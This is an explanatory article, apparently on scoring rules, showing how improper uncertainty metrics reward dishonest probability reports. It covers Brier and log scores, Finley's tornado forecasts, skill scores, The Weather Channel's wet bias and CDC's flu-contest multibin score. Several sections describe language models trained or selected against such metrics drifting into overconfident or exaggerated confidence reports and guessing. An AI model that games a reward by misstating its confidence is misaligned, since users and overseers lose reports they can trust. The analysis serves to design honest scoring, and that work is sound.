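# How uncertainty metrics for AI reward dishonest reporting when models are optimized against them

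## What makes an uncertainty score reward honest reporting

An uncertainty metric measures how well a forecaster or a computer model expresses what it does not know. Meteorologists developed many of these metrics to judge statements such as "70% chance of rain". AI developers now apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can state how likely an answer is to be right, rank their answers by certainty, or decline to answer. These metrics often start out as descriptions of past forecasts, but they also create incentives once people use them to pay forecasters, train models or choose between models. Under many common metrics, a dishonest report has the best expected score.

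The problem is older than AI. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters may start "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to predict the weather. Brier also called this "hedging", a term forecasters still use for reporting a probability that differs from one's belief to improve the expected score, whether the report is more extreme than the belief or nearer the middle. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers came to treat scores as payment schemes for experts. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), their central argument was that an expert's probabilities should not depend on which scheme is used.

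### The expected-score test

A forecaster holds a probability p (the belief) that an event will happen and states a probability q (the report). The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a function that turns q and y into a number, which is either a loss (lower is better) or a reward (higher is better).

For a language model, the event is usually "this answer is correct". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that although a written answer is either right or wrong, a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. The probability p can stand for how often the model is right across the cases it cannot tell apart, without requiring anything like inner conviction.

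To run the test, we fix p and calculate the average score for each possible q, giving weight p to the event happening and 1 − p to its not happening. We then find the q with the best average score.

The Brier score is the loss (q − y)². It costs (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so whatever the model believes, only an honest report gets the best expected score.

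The log score is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The second derivative is negative throughout, so q = p is the best report, as it is under the Brier score. The log score punishes false certainty far more harshly than the Brier score does, because a forecaster who states 1 and is wrong receives minus infinity.

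Now drop the square and use the absolute error |q − y|, which looks like the plainer way to measure a miss. The expected loss is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p),

a straight line in q. A sloping line has its lowest point at one end, so for any belief above one half the best report is 1, and for any belief below one half it is 0. At p = 0.7 the honest report has an expected loss of 0.42 and a claim of certainty has 0.30.

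Expected scores at a belief of p = 0.7:

| Report q | Brier score (loss) | Log score (reward) | Absolute error (loss) | Zero-one score (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986), a note in the US weather agency's library, addresses a question its author had once heard, "Why square anything?" The table suggests an answer. Claiming certainty gives a loss of 0.30 with or without the square, because at q = 1 both losses just count misses. Squaring lowers the loss for admitting doubt from 0.42 to 0.21, which is less than the loss for claiming certainty.

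### Strictly proper, proper and improper

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, though others may tie with it. It is strictly proper if the honest report is always the only one with the best expected score, as with the Brier and log scores. It is improper if, for some belief, a dishonest report has a better expected score, as with the absolute error. The standard treatment is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* by Gneiting and Raftery (2005). They credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952.

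The zero-one score in the last column of the table is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on whether the outcome reported as more likely occurred, so a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 gets the same expected score for stating 0.51, 0.7 or 1. Averaged over many cases, this score is the error rate, which Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, call the most popular performance measure in binary classification. They also correct bloggers who had called it improper. The score gives forecasters no reason to misreport, but also no reason to state 0.7 rather than 1, so anything else that favours one of the tied reports can determine which one they give.

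Brehmer and Gneiting mainly study a general way to repair an improper score. The scorer works out which report would have the best expected score if the forecaster believed the submitted probability, then grades that report instead. Under the absolute error, for example, a submission of 0.7 is graded as if it had been 1. Honesty becomes an optimal strategy because the scorer already makes the adjustment that would have benefited the forecaster. However, the repaired score can fail to distinguish between many reports. Repairing the absolute error produces the zero-one score, under which an honest report ties with many others.

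An improper score can push a forecaster towards false certainty or false doubt, and only calculating the expected loss shows which. Suppose a forecaster states a mean and a variance for tomorrow's temperature and believes the variance is 4. The predictive model choice criterion, a score from the statistical literature, adds the stated variance to the squared error of the mean. The forecaster expects a loss of 4 + 4 = 8 from an honest report, but only 4 from claiming zero variance. Dividing the squared error by the stated variance instead rewards overstating the variance. An honest report then has an expected loss of 1, a stated variance of 16 lowers it to 0.25, and larger variances lower it further. Unless someone caps the variance, there is no best report for the scorer to substitute for the forecaster's own.

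### The convex curve behind every proper score

Checking scores one at a time can show which ones reward honest reporting, but a theorem explains why they do. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a version for finitely many outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later completed it. Gneiting and Raftery call the form for yes-or-no events the Savage representation, after a 1971 paper by Savage, and give a rigorous version of it.

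Treat the score as a reward and let G(p) be what an honest forecaster with belief p expects to receive. Apart from technical conditions on infinite values, a rule for yes-or-no events is proper exactly when G is convex (it never bends downwards) and the rewards have the form

- S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens,
- S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not,

where G′ is the slope of G. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

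The forecaster's expected reward is the average of the two rewards with weights p and 1 − p, which simplifies to G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height, at the true belief p, of the tangent to the curve G at the report q. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so the expected reward is never more than G(p), and reporting q = p gives exactly G(p).

The Brier score comes from the parabola G(q) = q² − q, whose slope is 2q − 1. Substituting gives S(q, 1) = −(1 − q)² and S(q, 0) = −q², the Brier loss with its sign reversed. The log score comes from q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the negative of Shannon's entropy. The zero-one score, as a reward, comes from the V-shaped curve max(q, 1 − q). Each arm of the V has a single tangent line, so reports on the same arm tie.

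A convex curve is not enough to make a score reward honesty, as the absolute error shows. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that an honest forecaster's expected score traces the same curve under the absolute error as under the original two-category Brier score. Written as a reward, that curve is −2p(1 − p). But under the absolute error, the lines for individual reports are not tangent to it. At p = 0.7, the line for q = 0.7 has a slope of 0.4 and the curve has a slope of 0.8, so the line crosses the curve. The line for q = 1 is above the curve there, at −0.30 against −0.42, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects to gain 0.12 by exaggerating to 1.

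### How a metric becomes a target

Propriety matters little when a score only describes forecasts that people made for other reasons. Yates argues that propriety discourages hedging when a rule rewards the forecaster, but that a rule does not need to be proper to assess a finished collection of forecasts. These two uses are hard to keep separate in AI development, because developers can easily start using the score that describes a model to shape it.

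Training is the most direct way to optimize a model against a score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani and colleagues observe that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident correct answer, and they add a Brier term to the reward. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score as a loss for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

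A developer can also optimize a metric without training on it. Engineers adjust settings until the score on a validation set (questions held back from training) stops improving. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best. Companies compare candidate releases on public leaderboards. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes a benchmark's effect as training data from its effect on which models developers choose to release. Changing a leaderboard's scoring affects that choice, but it affects training only if the benchmark is also used as training data.

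Reports can become dishonest in any of these ways without any person or model intending to deceive. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some class of questions, and its stated confidence varies randomly between 0.6 and 0.9. Under absolute error, the average penalty is 0.46 for reports of 0.6 and 0.34 for reports of 0.9. Training therefore makes reports of 0.9 more common, then 0.95, and so on upwards. Selecting between checkpoints has the same effect, though more crudely. If two checkpoints have identical knowledge, the one that exaggerates more gets the better score, and the engineer keeps it.

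Rewards that fail the test appear in recent work. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a training reward that adds α·c for a correct answer and subtracts β·c for a wrong one, where c is a confidence score computed from the model's internal probabilities. The stated aim is a model that is confident when correct and uncertain when wrong. If the chance p of being correct is held fixed, the expected value of this term is c(αp − β(1 − p)), which is again linear in c. When α = β, the term favours the highest possible confidence whenever p exceeds one half, as the absolute error does. A larger β raises the value of p at which the term switches from favouring the lowest confidence to favouring the highest, but it still favours one extreme or the other.

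*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified form of the absolute error. The model loses reward in proportion to the distance between its stated confidence and a target, which blends the correctness of its answer with the share of correct answers in a group sampled for the same question. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, note that this reward is not proper. With equal weights, a large group and p = 0.7, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one, and the best report is 0.85. The best report moves closer to 0.7 as the group's share gets more weight. Calibration still improved in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, where the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 0.435 before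 training to 0.128 after. The expected-score test shows the direction in which a reward pushes, but it cannot be used to predict where a training run of some 120 steps will stop.

A reward based only on correctness is the same whatever confidence the model states. It is therefore proper only in the weakest sense, and does nothing to stop stated confidence from drifting. When Ma and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) attributes the overconfidence of models trained on human preferences to raters' liking for answers that sound confident.

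Writers on AI often treat such cases as examples of Goodhart's law. In Strathern's wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, arguing that optimization weakens the correlation between a score and the ability it once tracked. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that very strong selection can favour the models in which the measure and the goal differ most. Impropriety is a narrower fault and easier to diagnose, because a few lines of algebra reveal it before anyone trains on the score, whereas people usually discover Goodhart effects only afterwards. More data will not fix an improper score, because the dishonest report is the true optimum. With a strictly proper score, optimizing the report harder brings it closer to the model's belief.

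### The forms in which AI systems express uncertainty

Evaluators score more than stated probabilities. Ma and colleagues list three sources for a confidence figure: the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, a number that it writes out on request, and the agreement among several answers to the same question. Evaluators may also use only the order in which these figures rank the answers, checking whether right answers tend to rank above wrong ones. For quantities, a model can give an interval or a set of candidate values. It can also abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that accuracy-based evaluations reward unwarranted guessing, which is a form of misreporting that involves no number. The same test applies to all these forms if "report" means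 whatever the system submits.

Scoring abstentions and scoring probabilities are closely related. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and an abstention nothing, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. If the model is correct with probability p, its expected gain from answering is p − t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p exceeds t. If the model instead states a single confidence q, a program can answer for it at every threshold up to q and abstain above that. Added up over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the rewards total qy − q²/2, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected total, pq − q²/2, is highest at q = p. A strictly proper score thus tests a report against every threshold a user might care about. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that twice the total equals a Brier reward plus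 a point for being correct. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains stated confidence with the same formula, alongside a separate marker that the model uses to flag uncertainty during its reasoning.

### What propriety does not promise

A strictly proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs accurate. Brier's paper gives an example of ten forecasts for ten occasions, on three of which it rained. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to state a 0.3 chance of rain every time, which would score 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and lower is better. (Brier's formula counts rain and no rain separately, which doubles the figures of the version now common.) Both forecasters may be honest, but the one who made the actual forecasts knew more about when it would rain. The score reflects that difference,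 and later analysts split the score into a part for calibration and parts for other qualities.

*AlphaBet* (2026), a study of language-model agents that search for evidence and then forecast events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability supported by all the available documents and the probability supported by the documents the agent found. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability supported by the agent's findings and the probability it states. Under a strictly proper score, the agent's best strategy given its evidence is to close the reporting gap. But an agent that missed the decisive document can still sincerely state a badly mistaken probability.

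The theory also assumes an optimizer that finds the best report. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) extends the argument for honesty from forecasters to models, with the best expected score going to the model whose probabilities match those of the data. But training may not produce that model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stresses that reinforcement learning uses only the confidence values that the model happens to produce during training. A model that never states a confidence below 0.9 gets no evidence about how 0.7 would have scored. Small errors also give only a weak signal among noisy rewards. Under the Brier score, a model that believes 0.7 and states 0.75 loses only 0.0025 in expectation.

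Finally, the guarantee holds only on average. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a claim of certainty to beat the honest report 70% of the time. If the event happens, the Brier loss is 0 for claiming certainty and 0.09 for reporting 0.7. If it doesn't, the losses are 1 and 0.49, so the honest report has the lower expected loss. A forecaster paid by average score over many questions therefore does better to report honestly, but one paid only for coming out ahead on a single question does better to exaggerate, even though the score is strictly proper.

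## Hit rates and skill scores in tornado and rain forecasting

In July 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a three-month experiment in tornado forecasting. Finley had divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each were favourable for tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results in a single table and treats "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, as Finley did.

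| Forecast | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster could have reached 98.2% by saying "no tornado" every time. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to assume that forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado are equally difficult. Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of the occasions, so percent correct (which evaluators of language models call accuracy) mostly measured how often Finley had correctly forecast no tornado.

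Gilbert proposed two replacements. The first leaves out the correct "no tornado" forecasts and divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which gives 28/123 = 0.228. The second also removes the hits expected by chance. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction gives 0.216.

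The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied in *Science* that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the forecasts and that a guesser, who issues warnings at random at rate r, makes the rest. The hit rate, the share of tornadoes that had a warning, is then i + (1 − i)r. The false-alarm rate, the share of tornado-free occasions that had a warning, is (1 − i)r. Peirce used the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which equals i, as the measure of success. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Forecasters who never warn, always warn or warn at random score zero.

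Later meteorologists rediscovered both ideas and renamed them. Gilbert's first ratio is now called the "threat score" or "critical success index", and Peirce's score is called the "true skill statistic".

### The probability at which a warning pays

Each of these scores sets a cut-off probability above which a forecaster expects to gain by warning. Under percent correct, a forecaster who believes a tornado has probability p is right with probability p after a warning and 1 − p without one, so warning is better only when p exceeds one half. Tornadoes followed just 28 of Finley's 100 warnings. If he had issued none of them, he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72, bringing his total to 2,752.

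Under Peirce's score, a hit adds 1 divided by the number of tornadoes, and a false alarm subtracts 1 divided by the number of tornado-free occasions. With n occasions and a base rate s (the share of occasions with a tornado), the expected gain from one more warning is

p/(sn) − (1 − p)/((1 − s)n) = (p − s)/(s(1 − s)n),

treating s as fixed. This is positive exactly when p exceeds the base rate, which was 51/2,803, or 1.8%. One hit is worth as much as 54 false alarms.

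Under Gilbert's first ratio, the probability above which a warning improves the score depends on the forecaster's own record. An extra warning raises the ratio when the odds of a tornado, p/(1 − p), are above the ratio already achieved. Finley's ratio was 0.228, so an extra warning would have raised it when the probability of a tornado was above about 18.5%.

To see how much these incentives differ, suppose Finley had issued 500 more warnings when the chance of a tornado was 3%, and had correctly predicted 15 more tornadoes.

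| Strategy | Percent correct | Gilbert's first ratio | Gilbert's second ratio | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 0.228 | 0.216 | 0.523 |
| Never warn | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 extra warnings at 3% | 79.8% | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.641 |

Peirce's score improves and the other three get worse, although the forecaster's knowledge is the same in the first and last rows. None of these cut-offs is based on the harm done by a missed tornado or a needless alarm. In 1890 Nichols, another contributor to the debate, argued that the cut-off should depend on that harm, with more important events justifying a warning at a lower probability.

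Whether a forecaster who follows the cut-off is being dishonest depends on the question they were asked. Percent correct is equivalent to the zero-one score, and it gives a forecaster who must name the likelier outcome no reason to lie. But Finley had to judge whether conditions favoured tornadoes, and a forecaster can sincerely answer yes when the chance of a tornado is 28%, even though percent correct favours no. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* describes a property called consistency. A score is consistent with an instruction if following the instruction gives the best expected score. Percent correct is consistent with "warn when a tornado is more likely than not", and Peirce's score is consistent with "warn when the chance is above average".

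Even when the instruction matches the score, a yes/no forecast shows only which side of the cut-off the forecaster's probability was on. Under Peirce's score, a forecaster does best by issuing the same warning whether they believe the probability is 3% or 90%. Changing the score moves the cut-off but cannot recover the probability, because the forecaster never had to state it.

### Forecasting rain with probabilities

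Some participants in the debate already distrusted single scores for yes/no forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle wrote in 1888 that removing chance successes from mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". In 1893 the German meteorologist Köppen preferred to show the outcomes that followed each kind of forecast. For Finley's forecasts, tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado.

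Had Finley stated those two percentages as probabilities, 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.9% instead of "no tornado", his average Brier loss would have been 0.0153. Stating 0% every time would have given a loss of 0.0182, and stating the base rate every time 0.0179. The 0.0153 relies on hindsight, since Finley did not know the percentages in advance, but it shows that his warnings contained useful information, even though percent correct ranked them below never forecasting a tornado.

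When Brier proposed the score in 1950, he wrote that people generally agreed that a verification scheme should not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. He thought this was difficult, perhaps impossible, to achieve in general, but presented probability forecasts as one situation where it could be done. The Weather Bureau had by then tried the score for several months on experimental forecasts of rain in six-hour periods. Brier attributed the early criticism of it mostly to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how seldom forecasters could predict rain with much confidence. In 85 rain forecasts that he tabulated, it rained only half the time when forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more.

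Murphy and Epstein formally defined hedging in 1967, and Jolliffe quotes two maxims from their paper. One is that meteorologists should state their true beliefs. The other, from a 1952 panel discussion, is that a meteorologist whose forecasts are scored can and should be expected to hedge to get the best score. A strictly proper score reconciles the two because forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

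### How a skill score can undo propriety

A bare Brier score is hard to compare between places. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, stating 2% every day gives a loss of about 0.02, which would be a superb result in a rainy city. Meteorologists therefore often convert the loss B into a skill score,

skill = 1 − B/B₀,

where B₀ is the loss of a simple reference forecast. Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasts no better than the reference score 0. The usual reference states the base rate every day.

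Whether the skill score is proper depends on where that base rate comes from. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that if the base rate comes from other data, such as earlier years, B₀ is a constant. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the forecaster's incentives. But scorers usually take the base rate from the days they are scoring. B₀ then depends on the weather the forecaster is trying to predict, so some outcomes count for more than their probability warrants.

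A two-day example shows the effect. A forecaster believes that each day has a 20% chance of rain, independently of the other, and must submit both reports in advance. If both days are wet or both are dry, the same-sample base rate is 1 or 0, the reference forecast is perfect, and the skill score would require division by zero. If the scorer excludes those cases, every remaining sample has exactly one wet day, which is equally likely to be the first or the second, and B₀ is 0.25. Honest reports of 0.2 have a loss of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34 and a skill of 1 − 0.34/0.25 = −0.36. Reports of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25 and a skill of 0. To maximize expected skill, the forecaster should therefore report 50% on both days instead of the 20% they believe.

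The distortion shrinks as the sample grows, and its direction can change. With ten such days, the best report is 0.186, because samples with few wet days have a small B₀ and therefore get more weight. With a hundred days, it is about 0.194.

Scoring skill one day at a time encourages dishonest forecasts far more. Suppose the reference forecast is always 20%, and the scorer divides each day's loss by the reference's loss for that day. The divisor is 0.64 if it rains and only 0.04 if it doesn't, so an error on a dry day counts sixteen times as much as an equal error on a rainy day. A forecaster who also believes 20% gets the best expected score by stating about 1.5%. The expected skill is then 0.69, although the forecaster has no information beyond the reference forecast.

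Murphy showed in 1973 that both the individual and the collective skill score are improper. The individual score could encourage considerable hedging, while the collective score generally encouraged only a little and was close to strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more. Murphy also identified standardized versions of the Brier score that stay strictly proper. The simplest repair is to fix the base rate before the scored period begins. Doing so makes almost no difference to incentives for a large archive of forecasts, but it can for a contest of ten questions.

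### Propriety and equitability

Gilbert's complaint about percent correct points to a different desirable property of a score, which Gandin and Murphy named equitability in 1992. A score is equitable if all unskilled forecasts, such as constant or random ones, have the same expected score. Percent correct is far from equitable, since always saying "no tornado" scores 98.2% and always saying "tornado" scores 1.8%. Peirce's score is equitable. Gilbert's second ratio was later named the "equitable threat score", but Hogan argues in *Equitability revisited* that it is not equitable.

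In *The impenetrable hedge*, Jolliffe (2008) links both propriety and equitability to the wish to prevent hedging, and adds that neither is fully understood. Propriety removes the gain from misstating a belief, while equitability removes the temptation to give up forecasting and submit whichever unskilled forecast scores best, as a tornado forecaster could by never warning. In his slides, Jolliffe conjectures that equitability makes hedging impossible for yes/no forecasts, and notes that switching a random share of the forecasts from one category to the other lowers Peirce's score. He also asks whether random switching is the only way to depart from one's beliefs. The cut-off calculation suggests that it isn't, because a forecaster who puts the chance of a tornado at only 3% still gains by forecasting one.

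Equitability and strict propriety conflict for probability forecasts. Suppose it rains on 20% of days. Equitability requires "always 20%" and "always 50%" to have the same expected score. Strict propriety requires a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% to expect a better score from stating 20% than from stating 50%. No score can satisfy both, because the same two averages would have to be equal and different. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove this for scores that average a separate loss for each forecast, and suspect that it holds more widely.

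They regard propriety as more fundamental than equitability, which they consider largely irrelevant to probability forecasts. Without equitability, however, zero skill has no single meaning, because a system can score worse than a constant base-rate forecast but better than random probabilities. They suggest testing whether a system beats the best of all unskilled forecasts.

### Wet bias in commercial rain forecasts

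A forecaster can also misreport when no scoring formula rewards it. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from the American broadcaster's website with rainfall at 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time. From April to September the excess was 8.6 percentage points. When the site gave a 20% chance, it rained only 5.5% of the time, across 4,930 forecasts. Meteorologists call this tendency to overstate the chance of rain "wet bias".

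The Brier score would have penalized the inflated forecast. If the true chance of rain is 5.5%, stating 20% adds (0.20 − 0.055)² = 0.021 to an expected loss of 0.052. The usual explanation for the inflation is that viewers resent unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella for nothing. Their reactions act as an improper score. If their annoyance grew with the squared error, but counted about 4.3 times as much when it rained, the best report for a true 5.5% chance would be 20%.

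By that account, the same audience would also lead forecasters to state a true 50% as 81%, but Bickel and Kim found that near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. After working closely with a meteorologist and software designer at the company, they suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. An audience motive limited to low probabilities would also fit the figures, but the study contains no direct evidence of one.

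Later data make it seem even less likely that The Weather Channel had a fixed policy of pleasing viewers. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined 12.8 million forecasts from three providers for 734 weather stations, from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts still overstated the chance of rain by 3.2 percentage points in the cool half of the year. In the warm half, they overstated it by only 0.6 points, down from 6.4 in the earlier data. On average, the channel's forecasts for one to nine days ahead now slightly understated the chance of rain.

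The government's National Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain by more, 3.2 points in the cool season and 4.5 in the warm season. Part of that gap arose because its website did not display chances of 0% and rarely displayed 10%. Bickel and colleagues treated every blank as 0%, as they thought most readers would, so they counted some 10% forecasts as 0%.

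## The flu forecasting contest that gave credit for near misses

The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain even though no scoring formula rewarded it for doing so. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a flu forecasting contest for several years under a formula that did reward misreporting. The CDC had sensible reasons for choosing that formula.

The contest, FluSight, began with the 2013–14 flu season. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (2019), the CDC judged the first forecasts qualitatively, introduced the log score in 2014–15, and modified it before the 2015–16 season. The modification gave teams credit for probability they placed close to the right answer.

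### Seven targets and a window around each outcome

*Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) lists the contest's seven targets, all based on the percentage of outpatient visits that are for flu-like symptoms. Four were that percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The other three were the season's highest percentage, the week of that peak, and the onset week, meaning the first of three consecutive weeks at or above a baseline that CDC sets for each region and season.

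For each target, a team divided a total probability of 1 among the possible outcomes. The outcomes were weeks for onset and peak timing. For flu levels, they were bins 0.1 percentage points wide from 0 to 13%, plus one bin for anything higher.

The ordinary log score looks only at the probability on the outcome that occurred. CDC's version, the multibin log score, first adds the probability on the neighbouring outcomes. If p_t is the probability on outcome t, and y is the outcome that occurs, the reward is

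ln(p_{y−d} + … + p_y + … + p_{y+d}),

where d is the number of neighbours that count on each side. An example in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* has a team giving probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to a season starting in weeks 44, 45 and 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team receives ln 0.6 = −0.51. The ordinary log score would have given it ln 0.3 = −1.20.

In the 2015–16 contest, the window was one bin either side of the correct bin for every target (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019, *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*). For the next three seasons, it was one week either side for timing and five bins either side for flu levels, so a forecast within about half a percentage point of the actual level counted as accurate.

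The statistician Johannes Bracher criticized the score in a 2019 letter to *PNAS* and set out the details in a longer paper, *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019). The paper cites two arguments that other researchers had made for the window. One is that it measures "accuracy of practical significance", since a hospital preparing for a flu peak can tolerate an error of a few tenths of a point. The other is that, with a window, small data revisions hardly change a team's score. CDC corrects its flu figures after first publishing them, and a small correction can move the official outcome into the next bin.

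### Why the best report is too sharp

Bracher's proof shows that the multibin score is the ordinary log score in disguise, applied to a blurred copy of the forecast. To blur a forecast, replace each probability with the average of itself and its d neighbours on either side:

p̃_t = (p_{t−d} + … + p_{t+d})/(2d + 1).

The blurred probabilities still add up to 1 as long as the forecast puts nothing on the d outermost outcomes at each end, and adding empty outcomes to the list takes care of that. The sum inside the multibin score is then 2d + 1 times the blurred probability of the outcome that occurred, so

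multibin score = ln p̃_y + ln(2d + 1).

The last term is fixed at about 1.10 for a three-week window and 2.40 for an eleven-bin window. Only the first term, the log score of the blurred forecast, depends on what the team submits.

Suppose a team believes a distribution F and submits a distribution G. Because the log score is strictly proper, the team's expected reward is highest when the blurred version of G equals F. If the team honestly submits F, the scoring blurs it into something wider than the team's belief, so the team expects a lower reward than it would get from a sharper forecast that blurs into F. If no such forecast exists, the best report is the one whose blurred version has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from F, which is the expected log score a forecaster loses by reporting one distribution while believing another.

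Bracher works through four beliefs about the peak week, with a window of one week either side.

| Belief | Best report | Expected score if honest | Expected score of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each on weeks 3, 4 and 5 | 1 on week 4 | −0.270 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 on weeks 2 to 6 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 on weeks 3 to 5 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 on weeks 2 to 6 | 1/2 on week 3, 1/2 on week 5 | −0.637 | −0.462 |
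| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 on weeks 2 to 6 | 0.91 on week 3, 0.09 on week 5 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the first case, an honest team receives ln(2/3) if the peak comes in week 3 or week 5, because one of its three probabilities falls outside the window, and the maximum of 0 only if the peak comes in week 4. A team that claims to be certain of week 4 receives 0 in any of the three weeks. Most dishonest reports in this subject score better only on average, but this one never scores worse than the honest report in any week the team considers possible.

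The second row shows how to find the best report when an exact match exists. Week 2 should have a blurred probability of 1/12, so the probabilities on weeks 1, 2 and 3 must add up to 3/12, or 1/4, all of which goes on week 3. Week 3 should have a blurred probability of 1/4, so weeks 2, 3 and 4 must add up to 3/4, which leaves 1/2 for week 4. Continuing this way gives 1/4 for week 5 and nothing for week 6. The team therefore reports zero probability for weeks 2 and 6, even though it considers both possible.

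Under the third belief, the team thinks week 4 is twice as likely as any other week, yet its best forecast gives week 4 no probability and splits all of it between weeks 3 and 5. If week 4 turns out to be correct, the forecast still gets credit for the full probability of 1, because weeks 3 and 5 are each within one week of it.

No blurred forecast can match the fourth belief exactly. The team gives week 2 a probability of 0.6, but blurring spreads every probability over three weeks, so a blurred forecast can put at most 1/3 on any single week. The team's best option is to put most of its probability on week 3, because the window around that week covers weeks 2, 3 and 4, which together hold 92.5% of its belief. The team therefore reports that it is almost sure the peak will come in week 3, although it expects the peak in week 2.

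How much a team can gain by misreporting depends on how widely its belief is spread. Blurring changes a narrow forecast a great deal but barely changes a smooth one that spreads over many outcomes, so a team with that kind of smooth forecast loses little of its score by reporting honestly.

### Re-scoring the Los Alamos forecasts

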